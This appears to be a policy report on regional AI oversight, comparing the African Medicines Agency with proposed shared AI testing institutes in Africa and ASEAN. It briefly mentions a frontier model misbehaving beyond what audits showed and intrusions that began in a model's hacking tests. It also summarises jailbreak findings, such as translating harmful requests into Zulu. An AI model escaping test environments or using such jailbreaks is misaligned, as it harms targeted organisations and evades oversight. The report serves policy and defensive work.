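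## The African Medicines Agency as a precedent for a shared regulator

A government that demands a safety report from an AI developer needs staff who can evaluate it, and few African governments have them. The same governments had a similar shortage of experts in medicines and responded by creating a shared regulator, the African Medicines Agency (AMA), based in Kigali.

### From a harmonisation programme to an agency

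Before the agency existed, a company that wanted to sell one medicine in ten African countries had to apply ten times, to regulators with different standards. *The African Medicines Agency* (Ismail, Darko and colleagues, 2026) reports that neighbouring countries sometimes approved the same product several years apart. In 2009 the African Union launched the African Medicines Regulatory Harmonisation programme to bring the countries' systems closer together, mainly through regional communities. In the East African Community, for example, national experts reviewed applications jointly, and each country then made its own decision.

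The African Union's Executive Council endorsed a continental agency in 2015. The Assembly adopted the treaty on February 11, 2019, and it entered into force on November 5, 2021, after the 15th ratification. The agency had no head until June 2025, when Delese Mimi Darko, who had run Ghana's food and drug regulator, became its first Director-General. The agency began operating that October and formally took over the harmonisation programme in January 2026, according to the European Medicines Agency's page *African Medicines Agency (African Union)*.

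The agency is still being set up. Its seven expert committees, which will review products and inspect factories, took their oaths only on October 26, 2026, according to allAfrica's *L'Agence africaine du médicament franchit une nouvelle étape* (2026).

### Who has ratified

In July 2026, Darko told Adepoju (2026), in *Africa's New Medicines Regulator Wants to be More than Another Approval Channel*, that 33 of 55 states had ratified the treaty. Nigeria became the 34th in October, according to *Nigeria joins African Medicines Agency as 34th AU member state* (Obinna, 2026). South Africa, the continent's largest economy, has still not joined. Angola, Libya, Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo were also missing from a December 2025 list of members, and at most two of them can have joined since.

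This is a much better record than the Malabo Convention's 20 ratifications in twelve years. Egypt, Algeria, Nigeria, Morocco, Kenya and Ethiopia have ratified the medicines treaty, though all six were still outside the convention in July 2024. One likely reason is that the medicines treaty offers health ministries help with work they already do and leaves the final decisions to them.

Darko blames the remaining delays mostly on slow procedures in parliaments and attorneys general's offices, though she acknowledges that some national regulators feared the agency would take over their authority. A treaty that let a continental agency ban AI models would require governments to give up more authority, so it would probably move more slowly.

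### How a vaccine gets a continental opinion

The harmonisation programme tested the new system in a pilot from November 2023 to October 2025. One of the first products to complete it was Easy Six, a childhood vaccine against six diseases from the Indian company Panacea Biotec. The African Union's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, set out the rules in *Pilot of the Continental Listing of Medicinal Products* and the results in *Continental List of Human Medicinal Products with Positive Opinion* (2025). Under those rules, the vaccine's path was roughly this:

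1. Panacea expressed interest and agreed that the reviewers could share their reports with national regulators across Africa.
2. It filed one application in English, free of charge, on an electronic platform run by South Africa's regulator.
3. Experts from several national regulators assessed the vaccine's quality, safety and efficacy, in up to three rounds. Inspectors visited the factory in northern India.
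4. The expert committee gave a positive opinion, and the programme's steering committee put the vaccine on a continental list on March 25, 2025. The listing lasts five years.
5. Panacea could then apply to each country where it wanted to sell the vaccine and pay the national fee. The programme expected each regulator to use the shared reports and decide within 60 days.

The last step depends on reliance, in which a regulator uses another regulator's assessment when making its own decision. AUDA-NEPAD's *Guidance on Eligibility Criteria for Priority Medicinal Products Through Continental Assessments* stresses that the relying regulator remains responsible for the decision. In the European Union, by contrast, a central authorisation is valid in all 27 member states.

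African governments kept the last step national partly because they did not want to hand over that power, and partly because their legal systems differ. A third reason is that someone in each country has to check that the vaccine arriving at the port is the one the experts approved, watch for side effects and recall bad batches, and an office in Kigali can't do that for 55 countries.

Reliance spares regulators from repeating the same scientific work. In an invented example, a full review takes six months of an expert's time, and checking another regulator's review takes two weeks. Ten countries working separately would use 60 months of expert time, while one shared review and ten checks would use about 11 months.

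### What the pilot achieved

Eighteen manufacturers submitted expressions of interest for 64 products. The programme shortlisted 24 and dropped three that did not meet its terms, which left 21. It listed 12 of these and rejected two. The European Medicines Agency counts the other seven as withdrawn, whereas Ismail and colleagues describe them as deferred for the new agency to consider. The difference matters because a company may withdraw a product it expects to fail.

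The first five products took 194 to 208 days, just within the 210-day target. Ismail and colleagues give the same range for the whole pilot, so their figure may not cover the seven products listed later. The range also seems to leave out some waiting time. Applications were originally due by the end of February 2024, almost 13 months before the first listings. According to AUDA-NEPAD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the organisers considered extending the deadline by two to three months, but even a company that applied at the end of May would have waited about 300 days.

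National approvals followed quickly in some countries. Côte d'Ivoire took two working days to approve one product, Tanzania ten, Ghana 21 and Zambia 28. *A Continental First*, by Ismail and Gold, gives the fullest count, up to about the middle of 2025. Its labels for applications and approvals appear to be reversed, since as printed Botswana authorised five products after receiving one application. If the labels are swapped, companies made 28 national applications for the first five products and won 21 approvals in ten countries. Ethiopia approved all five products and Botswana only one. The maximum would have been 275 approvals, for five products in 55 countries, but the companies had not yet applied in most countries.

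Ismail and Gold contrast these results with the 24 to 48 months that approval takes in some of the same countries. The comparison is flattering because the usual delays cover all kinds of medicines, while the African experts were reviewing products that had been in use for a decade. The first five products included the cancer drug Keytruda and two forms of the vaccine Gardasil 9, which American regulators had approved in 2014.

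Most of this evidence also comes from people with a stake in the project. Darko runs the agency, Ismail worked for the programme that ran the pilot, and Gold consulted for the Gates Foundation, which helped pay for it. Independent evidence is scarce. A literature review, *Pharmaceutical regulatory harmonization in Africa*, found few rigorous evaluations of reliance and little evidence on its long-term results.

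The insiders admit, however, that the expert committee met too rarely, so some applications waited weeks for discussion. Several regulators did not know whether to request samples or how to handle later changes to a product, and many went back to doing their own full reviews. Manufacturers often needed several attempts to complete an application, as Darko wrote in The New Times' *Building Africa's Pharmaceutical Future Starts With Regulation* (2026).

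National law was another obstacle. The African Union published a model law on medicines in 2016, but by 2019 only five countries had fully adopted it. Ismail and colleagues write that only some of the states that ratified the treaty have formally permitted their regulators to rely on the agency's work. This is hard to reconcile with their statement elsewhere in the article that 31 national regulators have provisions for doing so.

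### Who pays for the agency

The European Union has given the European Medicines Agency €10 million to spend on the African Medicines Agency's behalf. The grant began in May 2023 and now runs until January 2029, so it averages less than €2 million a year. Part of it paid for assessing ten of the products in the pilot, which the Gates Foundation co-funded. Regulators in eight European countries also received grants to train African regulators.

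Each state that ratifies the treaty owes a seed contribution of $100,000, and Seychelles has promised double that, according to Health Policy Watch's *Call for 24 Countries to Ratify African Medicines Agency Treaty 'Without Delay'*. The agency's 2025 plan put staff costs at $7.57 million for eight months, with a core team of 43. If all 34 states paid the basic amount, the resulting $3.4 million would cover less than four months of that payroll. The agency also wants to hire another 150 people by 2030.

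Outsiders cannot tell how large the gap is. Adepoju reported in July 2026 that the agency had not published a detailed breakdown of its budget, staffing or long-term income. It aims to fund itself by 2030, partly by charging companies for reviews and inspections. Salami and Agogo (2026), in *Charting a new course*, warn that the agency could lose its independence if its main funders have interests of their own.

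This problem would be worse for an AI regulator. A drug company will pay for a review that helps it enter new markets, but a developer that already sells everywhere has no reason to. The regulator might then depend on donations from the developers it judges. It would also compete with them for staff, and they pay far more than an African public agency could.

### What drug regulators had that AI regulators lack

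The medicines agency coordinates powers and skills that already existed in its member states. Few of them exist for frontier AI.

| What drug regulation had | Position for frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Legal power to refuse a product | The EU can restrict a model. African governments can block services, but do not approve models before release |
| Trained assessors | A few government institutes and independent evaluators, mostly in rich countries |
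| Accepted trial methods | Many tests, but no agreed pass mark |
| Companies that apply | Developers sell in Africa without applying |

Legal power matters most because it is why companies apply. A company generally cannot sell a new vaccine until the national regulator approves it, so the continental review offered Panacea a quicker way to meet requirements it already faced. AI developers face no comparable requirement, so an AI agency would have to introduce the first one. A developer that already sells subscriptions in Lagos would not volunteer for review unless it wanted good relations with African governments or expected them to pass stricter laws later.

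The agency helps companies that want to be regulated once instead of many times, so it offers little evidence about how to compel a reluctant one. Michel Sidibé, the African Union's envoy for the agency, argues that a continent of 55 separate markets gives manufacturers too little reason to invest. African governments have an industrial motive too, since the continent imports about 99% of its vaccines and over 70% of its medicines. The closest equivalent to these manufacturers in AI is probably a Ugandan or Nigerian firm that builds products on Qwen or Gemma and would like one set of rules for the whole continent. Such a firm might welcome an AI agency but cannot change how Alibaba or Google tests its models.

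The gap in expertise looks easier to close. The World Health Organization (WHO) rates national medicines regulators on four levels, and nine in Africa had reached the third by October 2025, according to Salami and Agogo. Those regulators supplied much of the expertise for the pilot, which drew on 78 assessors and 72 inspectors from across the continent. No African country has a comparable team for frontier models, but a useful one could be much smaller than 150 people because only a handful of developers make them.

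Test methods are a harder problem. In a typical vaccine trial, researchers give some volunteers the vaccine and others a placebo, then count how many in each group fall ill. Regulators around the world accept this method and broadly agree on how to read the results. AI evaluators can measure how often a model does something harmful in a simulation, but they have not agreed on how high that rate must be before a government should refuse the model. Simulations may also miss the danger. Anthropic's audits did not show how severely Mythos 5 would misbehave, so a panel of African experts that read them before release would probably have approved the model.

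Refusing an AI model also protects people less than refusing a medicine. If Kenya rejects a faulty vaccine and guards its borders, few Kenyans will receive it, but a model it rejects can still break into a Kenyan company's computers from a server abroad. Joint review could help African governments decide which models to use in hospitals and ministries, but it would do little about accidents in a developer's own tests.

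### Sixteen years against a few months

The African Union needed 16 years to get from a harmonisation programme to a working medicines agency. At that pace, a bloc that started on AI in 2027 would have its agency in 2043. Even the last stage, from the treaty's entry into force in November 2021 to the agency's opening, was slow by the standards of AI. ChatGPT was released after the treaty took effect, and its developer replaced the underlying model several times before the agency opened.

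The agency's review times would not suit AI either. Its first round of assessment can take 100 days. Anthropic released its first Mythos model in April 2026, and customers had Mythos 5 by June 12, when a review begun at the first model's release would still have been in its first round. A five-year listing would make no sense for a product with such a short life.

An AI reviewer could reduce this problem by assessing the developer as well as each model. Drug inspectors similarly check that a factory follows good manufacturing practice, and that check covers every batch it makes afterwards. A developer's arrangements for securing its test environments and reporting incidents change more slowly than its models, so reviewers could examine those arrangements once a year and run a short set of tests on each new release.

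Useful cooperation also takes less time than the figure of 16 years suggests. The pilot produced its first listings 17 months after it invited applications, before the agency had a Director-General. It did so by borrowing staff from national regulators and a computer system from South Africa. But it could move this fast only because regulators had spent the previous decade learning to work together and already had powers and test methods that dated from well before then.

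### Working before everyone has joined

South Africa's part in the project is the best evidence that governments can cooperate on reviews without waiting for a treaty. Its regulator, SAHPRA, hosted the pilot's applications although the country had not ratified the treaty. In February 2026 SAHPRA announced that it had set up a way to rely on the agency's assessments (*African Medicines Agency (AMA) Continental Listing Procedure*, 2026). Angola, Mozambique and the Democratic Republic of the Congo were also outside the treaty when each approved one of the first five products.

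This openness weakens one reason to ratify. Darko says that only parties to the treaty will benefit from the agency's future central approvals, which would give other countries a reason to join. If South Africa can keep using the assessments without joining, that incentive will be weak. An AI review body would face the same choice between sharing its results widely and keeping them for members.

Smaller groups of regulators can start sooner. In February 2025 Africa's stronger medicines regulators signed an agreement to rely on one another's work and use common application procedures. The German development agency GIZ, which supported the agreement, describes it in *African Medicines Agency Debuts at the African Union Summit*. The regulators of Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa could sign a similar agreement for AI once they have staff to do the reviews.

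The continental medicines procedure lets African experts use assessments from the WHO and established regulators, such as those in Europe and the United States. An African AI team could likewise start from a developer's European risk assessment and spend its time on what it omits, such as tests in African languages. The developer would have to allow the assessment to be shared. The medicines pilot secured this permission by making it a condition of applying.

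The review body would still need a way to get developers to apply. A group of ministries could agree to buy AI services only from developers that the body had reviewed. AUDA-NEPAD similarly meant its list of medicines to support joint buying as well as national approvals. Countries could instead pass national laws first. If Kenya, Nigeria and Ghana each required a safety report and agreed to accept one shared review, AI developers would be in something like Panacea's position, though only in those three countries.

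## Shared institutes for testing frontier models

A review body that starts from a developer's own risk assessment needs someone to check that assessment. Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada and several other countries have set up AI safety institutes for this purpose. These public bodies run their own evaluations of frontier models, but almost none can approve or ban a model. A bloc could probably run a small shared institute for about $5 million a year and wouldn't need a treaty to start one.

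### How an institute tests a model

Suppose a Southeast Asian institute wants to know whether a new model helps criminals more readily in Javanese than in English. Its work would go roughly like this:

1. It asks the developer for access and signs an agreement on confidentiality, including what it may publish.
2. It chooses the threats to test, such as requests for malicious software or for help with fraud.
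3. It writes several hundred harmful requests in English, has native speakers put them into natural Javanese, and sends both sets to the model. Another AI model may grade the answers first, with people checking a sample.
4. It sends the developer a full report and gives governments a shorter version without the requests that worked.
5. After the developer has made changes, it repeats the test with some new requests, in case the developer fixed only the examples in the report.

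A test needs enough requests to tell a real difference between languages from luck. If the model gives in to 5% of requests in English and 10% in Javanese, 100 requests in each language are too few, while 500 would usually be enough. Rare behaviour is harder to catch. If a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 runs, there is about a one in ten chance that the behaviour will appear in a test of 100 runs.

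Tests of hacking ability need more equipment, because the institute has to build a realistic copy of a network, such as a payment company's, and let the model attack it. The summer's intrusions began in tests of this kind, so a regional institute should probably wait to run such tests until it has staff who can keep the test network isolated.

### What different kinds of access reveal

What a tester can find depends largely on what the developer hands over, and when.

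| Access | What the tester receives | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The product customers use, after release | Weak refusals, errors in local languages and other behaviour that any user could trigger |
| Early | The product, or a nearly final version, before release | The same failures, while the developer can still fix them before launch |
| Deep | Versions without safeguards, the model's reasoning or weights, and records of training and testing | What the model could do if its safeguards failed, why they fail, and accidents inside the company |

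Testers can use public access without negotiating with the developer, but the developer may suspend an account that sends hundreds of harmful requests. Testers can't easily tell whether a refusal came from the model itself or from a filter around it. Some of the strongest models, such as Mythos 5.2, are not available to the public.

Deep access makes a tester much more effective. In 2025 OpenAI gave the British institute unreleased versions of its safeguards, a version of a model trained not to refuse requests, and the reasoning of an internal safety monitor. The institute sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. Anthropic let the British and American institutes test several versions of the filters it uses to block dangerous requests. The institutes found a way around the filters that was serious enough for Anthropic to restructure them.

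An open-weight developer gives everyone part of this deep access when it publishes a model. An institute can remove the safeguards from Qwen or Kimi and study the model's internal workings without anyone's permission. But the institute still won't see the developer's training records or learn about accidents in the developer's laboratories.

A bloc needs only public or early access to test models in regional languages. It would need something closer to METR's access to Anthropic's transcripts to learn about incidents like the summer's break-ins, and few developers would give that to an institute they had never worked with.

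### What a small institute would cost

Britain's institute is the largest, with a budget of about £66 million (US$88 million) a year and more than 100 technical staff. Canada's government promised its much smaller institute C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year.

A regional institute that tested five models a year in ten languages could be smaller still. The figures below are guesses.

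| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers and researchers | 12 people at $150,000 | $1.8 million |
| Language specialists, managers and support staff | 8 people at $80,000 | $0.6 million |
| Rented chips for open-weight models | 64 H100s at $2 an hour | $1.1 million |
| Use of closed models | Some free, most at normal prices | $0.5 million |
| Translators and part-time reviewers | 600 requests in each language | $0.1 million |
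| Secure premises, travel and legal advice | | $0.6 million |

The total is a little under $5 million. Split equally, that would be about $450,000 a year for each ASEAN member or $90,000 for each African Union member. The African Union share is slightly less than the one-off contribution that states owe the African Medicines Agency, though a testing institute would need the money every year.

The language work is cheap. Having two native speakers read each answer would take 60,000 readings a year, which would cost $45,000 at three minutes per reading and $15 an hour. Hiring the 12 engineers would be harder than finding the money, because developers pay much more.

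A shared institute would also make the bloc's demands cheaper to meet. In the earlier examples, the assumed cost to a developer of safety tests in several regional languages was $20 million a year. If the institute ran the tests and the developer only had to fix the problems found, its cost might fall to $5 million. Anthropic would then give in to the African Union if it saw at least a 0.8–3.3% chance of exclusion, instead of 3–13%.

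### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

On October 26, 2025, ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration establishing an AI safety network, ASEAN AI SAFE. The declaration (ASEAN, 2025) opens with the members' shared interest in "unlocking the significant potential" of AI while reducing its risks. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* describes the network as voluntary and non-binding. Its role is to share knowledge, coordinate research, bring different disciplines together and help governments develop safeguards. It also supports two existing groups of officials, including ASEAN's working group on AI governance.

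None of these functions involves testing frontier models, although coordinated research could include it. The declaration left the network's funding and working arrangements to the digital ministers, led by Malaysia. As ASEAN's chair, Malaysia had made the network one of its "Priority Economic Deliverables", according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025). That label suggests safety was partly a means of getting people to trust and adopt AI.

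The opening has been delayed. Engku Ab Latif's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Regional HQ To Be Established In Kuala Lumpur* (2025) reports that two days after the leaders' decision, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, promised a headquarters in Kuala Lumpur early the next year. According to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025), Malaysia would first present a detailed proposal to the digital ministers in January. Once they approved it, a dedicated secretariat would run the network and a council of senior officials would set its direction.

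After the ministers met in Hanoi that month, Gobind announced that they had endorsed the declaration and that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur (Bernama, *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur*, 2026). But the leaders had already adopted the declaration, and the report mentions no operating plan, budget or opening date. Six months later, ASEAN's secretary-general told a meeting in Shanghai that the network "will be formally established within this year" (Kao, *Remarks by H.E. Dr. Kao Kim Hourn, Secretary-General of ASEAN*, 2026).

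ASEAN does not seem to have announced the network's opening, budget or staff by the end of the Manila summit in mid-November. The network could still open in December. A delay of less than a year is not unusual for a new international office, but it leaves the network with no known record of testing anything.

The secretariat might be more useful if it coordinated testing instead of building its own laboratory. Singapore already has a safety institute, based on the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which opened in 2022 with S$50 million of public money. Singapore's engineers could run the tests, while the secretariat asked members which failures worry them, recruited native speakers and passed the results to all 11 governments. Some members might object to depending on one neighbour, so the results should belong to the network.

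### African proposals and Kenya's seat

The African Union does not seem to have created or funded a continental testing institute, though Segun and colleagues have called for an African safety institute. They also proposed tests in more than 25 languages and a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security. The University of Cape Town hosts an African research hub on AI safety, peace and security.

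In October 2026 Eswatini's standards authority and the organisation AICE Africa launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence in Mbabane. According to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026), the centre aims to build Africa's ability to assess, govern and certify AI systems. Omelo writes in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* that it is also meant to make Africa less dependent on outside assessments.

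The centre will train people and help businesses adopt AI, but its testing laboratory is still a proposal. The laboratory would check how well AI systems suit local conditions, which is useful to a bank choosing software to approve loans. Testing whether a frontier model can break out of a sealed environment is quite different work. But a standards authority knows how to certify products and inspect laboratories, and an African testing institute would need both skills.

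Kenya was a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began work in San Francisco in November 2024 and replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement" and "evaluation" a year later. The other founders were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Kenya was the only African member and had no testing institute of its own when it joined.

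Kenya's seat lets its researchers help design tests and learn how others run them. It gives them no right to see a model before release, because each institute negotiates its own access. Kenya also represents only itself, whereas the European Union has a seat as a bloc. If the African Union wanted to use Kenya's seat, it could pay for a few researchers from other countries to join the Kenyan team and bring tests in Hausa, Amharic or Zulu.

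### Whether regional testers find what developers miss

Segun and colleagues, among others, argue that testers from a region will find failures that developers in California or Hangzhou would overlook. The evidence supports this for language-related failures, but there is little evidence that it holds for the most dangerous capabilities.

In late 2024, Singapore organised the largest regional exercise with Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit. Fifty-four experts from nine Asian countries came to Singapore, and more than 300 other people took part online. They looked for cultural bias in four models: Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama, Cohere's Aya and SEA-LION, which Singapore developed for Southeast Asian languages. Participants wrote in English and in languages such as Thai, Vietnamese and Malay.

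Of the answers counted as biased, 69% were in regional languages and 31% in English. These shares depend partly on how often people tried each language, so they are not failure rates. Gender bias was the most common kind, at 26%, followed by bias about race, religion or ethnicity at 23%. The exercise found real faults, but a stereotype about women in a Thai answer is very different from the dangers that make frontier models a security concern.

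The international network's joint tests came closer to those dangers.

| Date | What the institutes tested | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Academic knowledge, invented facts and language ability in Meta's Llama 3.1 | Several |
| Early 2025 | Whether Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 refused harmful requests | Ten, including Malay, Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi |
| July 2025 | Whether AI agents leaked data, helped with fraud or could carry out cyberattacks | Several, including Kiswahili |

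Singapore led the second exercise, and Kenya took part. The institutes translated more than 6,000 requests covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (requests worded to get round a model's safeguards). Both AI models and people graded the answers. Safeguards were often somewhat weaker in other languages than in English, and were weakest against jailbreaks. The AI graders sometimes disagreed with the human ones, so an institute that relied on automatic grading could misjudge a model in the languages the institute was set up to test.

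In the third exercise, the institutes mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, and they cautioned against treating the scores as a ranking of models. That is sensible. After three exercises, though, the network had produced better testing methods but little that a government could use to decide whether a particular model was safe.

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach at Brown University translated 520 harmful requests into other languages with an ordinary translation tool and sent them to OpenAI's GPT-4. The model gave harmful help with fewer than 1% of the requests in English but 53% in Zulu. An attacker who tried Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani in turn would have succeeded with 79% of the requests. Someone in Chicago could have used the Zulu weakness as easily as someone in Durban, so a safeguard that fails in one African language can be bypassed from anywhere.

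These researchers worked without an institute and had only public access to the models, which suggests that simple tests can find a lot. But all of the models are now old, and developers have had years to train on more languages. None of the exercises established whether the developers already knew about the faults. A regional institute would have to repeat the tests on current models to show that it could still find anything new.

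National institutes have the better record on dangers that don't depend on language. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick that misled the AI could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI's testers had missed this. Finding it took skilled security engineers but no knowledge of a particular region.

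### What the EU can demand

The European Union's AI Office is the only regional tester that can compel a developer to cooperate. Under the AI Act, the Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents don't show whether it complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It can require access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint outside experts to run the tests. It can fine a developer that refuses, up to the same limits as for other breaches.

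The office's capacity is much more modest than its powers. In 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million over several years for outside help, mostly with tests for dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Even with the cost of the Commission's 38 enforcement staff, this is less than Britain spends on its institute in a year.

Other blocs could benefit from the European Union's powers under its AI Act, which lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement protects that information. An African or ASEAN body could seek such an agreement and ask for the test results that concern its region. But it would probably have to be a public authority with regulatory duties, and a voluntary network like ASEAN's is not one.

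### Why developers let testers in

Developers cooperate with institutes that have no legal power over them partly because they get free expert help. Governments also have secret knowledge about nuclear weapons and cyberattacks that companies can't easily get elsewhere. Developers also much prefer that testers find flaws before criminals do. OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws within one working day.

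Companies also have political reasons to open their models to testers. They can argue that binding rules are unnecessary, and a good relationship may help them sell to the testers' government. A small regional institute has less to offer on all these points. Its best contribution is probably native speakers and local knowledge, such as how fraud on a Kenyan mobile payment service works.

Voluntary access has proved unreliable. In November 2023 leading developers agreed at a summit in Britain that governments should be able to test new models before release. Politico reported the following April that most of them had not given the British institute that access. Google gave the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model in March 2025. Sixty British politicians later accused the company of breaking its promises, but Google kept selling the model and faced no penalty.

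If a developer refuses to cooperate, an institute can still test the public version of the model and announce the refusal. It doesn't need permission to test open-weight models. The American centre tested several DeepSeek models in September 2025 and found that one complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when the tester used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models.

The centre is part of the US Commerce Department, which wants American companies to win customers from DeepSeek, so readers in Jakarta or Nairobi might reasonably want a second opinion. A bloc with no frontier developer of its own would be a more credible judge of American and Chinese models, provided it didn't depend on either country for funding.

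### Whether a tester needs the power to block

Critics of voluntary testing argue that a tester who can't stop a release has little influence. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued in 2024 that testing should be part of a regulatory system with legal powers to obtain access and keep unsafe models off the market. Without those powers, the developer chooses what the tester sees and for how long, and can release the model whatever the tester finds. A tester that publishes embarrassing results may also lose access to the next model. Schwab and colleagues found no law outside the EU that requires developers to evaluate their models.

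The British institute says it is not a regulator and does not certify models as safe. Defenders of this approach think a voluntary tester learns more, because engineers talk more freely to a colleague than to someone who might fine them. They can also point to problems that developers fixed without any threat of penalties.

The two sides are largely describing different kinds of findings. A developer will usually fix a filter that works poorly in Zulu, because the fix takes little work and the flaw is embarrassing. It is much less likely to delay a major release by two months because a small institute is worried about how the model behaves in simulations. The institute has influence over that kind of decision only if someone with power acts on its report, such as a ministry that won't buy the model or a regulator in Brussels.

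A practice from computer security could strengthen a testing institute without giving it legal powers. Project Zero, a Google team that searches for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives a company 90 days to repair a flaw and then publishes the details whether or not the company is ready. Because the rule is the same for everyone, companies can't bargain over each case. A regional institute could set a similar deadline for AI developers and then publish a summary of the flaw, leaving out any prompts that would help criminals.

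The deadline would give developers a reason to act, but it might also lead some to refuse early access. An institute would lose less from a refusal if it already had a good public testing programme, so it should probably build that programme first.

### Common tests and borrowed powers

Results from one institute are more useful if others accept them. As with medicines, acceptance requires agreement on methods, which Singapore has been working towards through several channels.

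In April 2026, Singapore proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, according to MLex's *Singapore proposes global standard for generative-AI testing* (2026). The standard would cover benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. It is meant to let different testers reproduce and compare results. In *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's intervention*, the digital minister presents this work as part of building trust, since people won't use technology they don't trust.

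Singapore took a broader proposal to the United Nations General Assembly on September 26. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked governments to consider a framework convention on AI safeguards and called for rigorous testing before deployment. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he suggested a new international institution might set common technical standards, as the International Telecommunication Union does for telecommunications. *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (CNA, 2026) also reports that the proposal includes common testing standards. Balakrishnan wanted every state to have a meaningful stake, including those without advanced models.

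A common method would let a small institute run the standard test in Javanese and compare its score directly with Britain's score in English, but it would not by itself set an agreed pass mark. A UN convention would also take years, and Balakrishnan thought it was too late to call for a halt to AI development.

Singapore's next proposal was narrower and could start much sooner. At an online meeting of leaders on October 28, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong suggested a pilot in which interested countries would exchange reports of serious AI incidents and near misses, as aviation authorities do. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that Wong said knowledge about the safety of frontier models currently comes from their developers, although users also see failures. Existing reporting duties don't cover many of those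 failures.

The countries would first agree on categories of incident and what each report should contain. Wong was speaking to the European Commission and 22 countries that had jointly called for control of frontier models in September, and wanted small groups from different regions to lead the practical work. ASEAN's network could collect reports from banks, hospitals and ministries across Southeast Asia without any developer's consent. These reports wouldn't cover accidents inside a laboratory, so the pilot would complement but could not replace a 72-hour rule.

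Two richer neighbours offered ASEAN help at its November summit. On November 16 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a digital package that includes developing AI safety standards and training workers. According to The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026), Albanese gave little detail about how Australia would fund or carry out the package. The next day Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said Japan and ASEAN had started a partnership on AI safety and security, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik Việt Nam's *ASEAN* (2026). That report mentions no budget or testing programme either.

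Australia might contribute most through a law its government plans to introduce in early 2027. The law would require companies to allow independent evaluations of their models and to maintain security controls at every stage of development. If parliament passes it, Australian testers could obtain access that ASEAN's network can only request. ASEAN could offer to supply tests in Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese and ask for the results in return. The law would have to allow Australia to share the results, so ASEAN's governments should raise this while the bill is still in draft.

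## How outside governments and separate national deals divide a bloc

Any ASEAN member can block a common rule on incident reporting, so an outsider that opposes the rule has to persuade only one of the 11 governments. The African Union's Assembly can decide by a two-thirds vote if it fails to reach consensus, so an outsider would need 19 of its 55 members to block a rule there. An outsider could also weaken an African treaty after adoption by persuading a few of the largest economies not to ratify it.

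Outsiders usually divide a bloc by offering a member government something it wants more than a common rule. A developer can offer free subscriptions or training. Its home government can offer lower tariffs, chips or military help in return for promises that conflict with the bloc's position. Outsiders may do this without intending to divide the bloc. American trade negotiators mostly want to protect American companies, but a promise they obtain from one member can still make a common rule impossible.

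### What Malaysia and Cambodia promised

On October 26, 2025, the day ASEAN's leaders adopted their declaration on an AI safety network, Malaysia and Cambodia each signed a trade agreement with the United States. The United States kept a 19% tariff on most Malaysian goods and granted zero duties on selected products, according to The Sun's *Malaysia granted 19% reciprocal tariff, zero duties on selected goods*. Four of Malaysia's promises in the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) relate to AI.

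| Article | Malaysia's promise | Likely effect on AI safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | To avoid "measures that discriminate against U.S. digital services" | A reporting duty should cover developers of every nationality |
| 3.3 | To "consult with the United States" before any new digital trade agreement that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests" | Washington could object to an ASEAN agreement on AI before Malaysia signs it |
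| 3.4 | Not to make American companies hand over technology, source code or "other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business | Malaysia might be unable to demand model weights or unpublished test results before a model goes on sale |
| 5.2 | To "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" | Malaysia has less freedom to use Chinese suppliers as an alternative |

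The agreement leaves more room for safety rules than the table suggests. Article 3.4 does not apply to government procurement, so Malaysia could still ask for test results in a purchasing contract. A regulator may also demand source code for a specific investigation, for example after an accident. A footnote to Article 3.2 affirms Malaysia's right to regulate in the public interest. A 72-hour notice rule would probably be compatible with the agreement, although a developer might claim that some incident details are proprietary.

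Article 3.3 is the greatest threat to a common position. It would require Malaysia to consult Washington, though Malaysia may not have to consult Jakarta. It does not give Washington a veto, and the agreement does not define "essential" interests. Another article, on services, exempts Malaysia's commitments to ASEAN, but Article 3.3 has no such exemption.

Cambodia also promised not to discriminate against American digital services or impose digital services taxes on American companies. It is less clear whether its agreement has taken effect.

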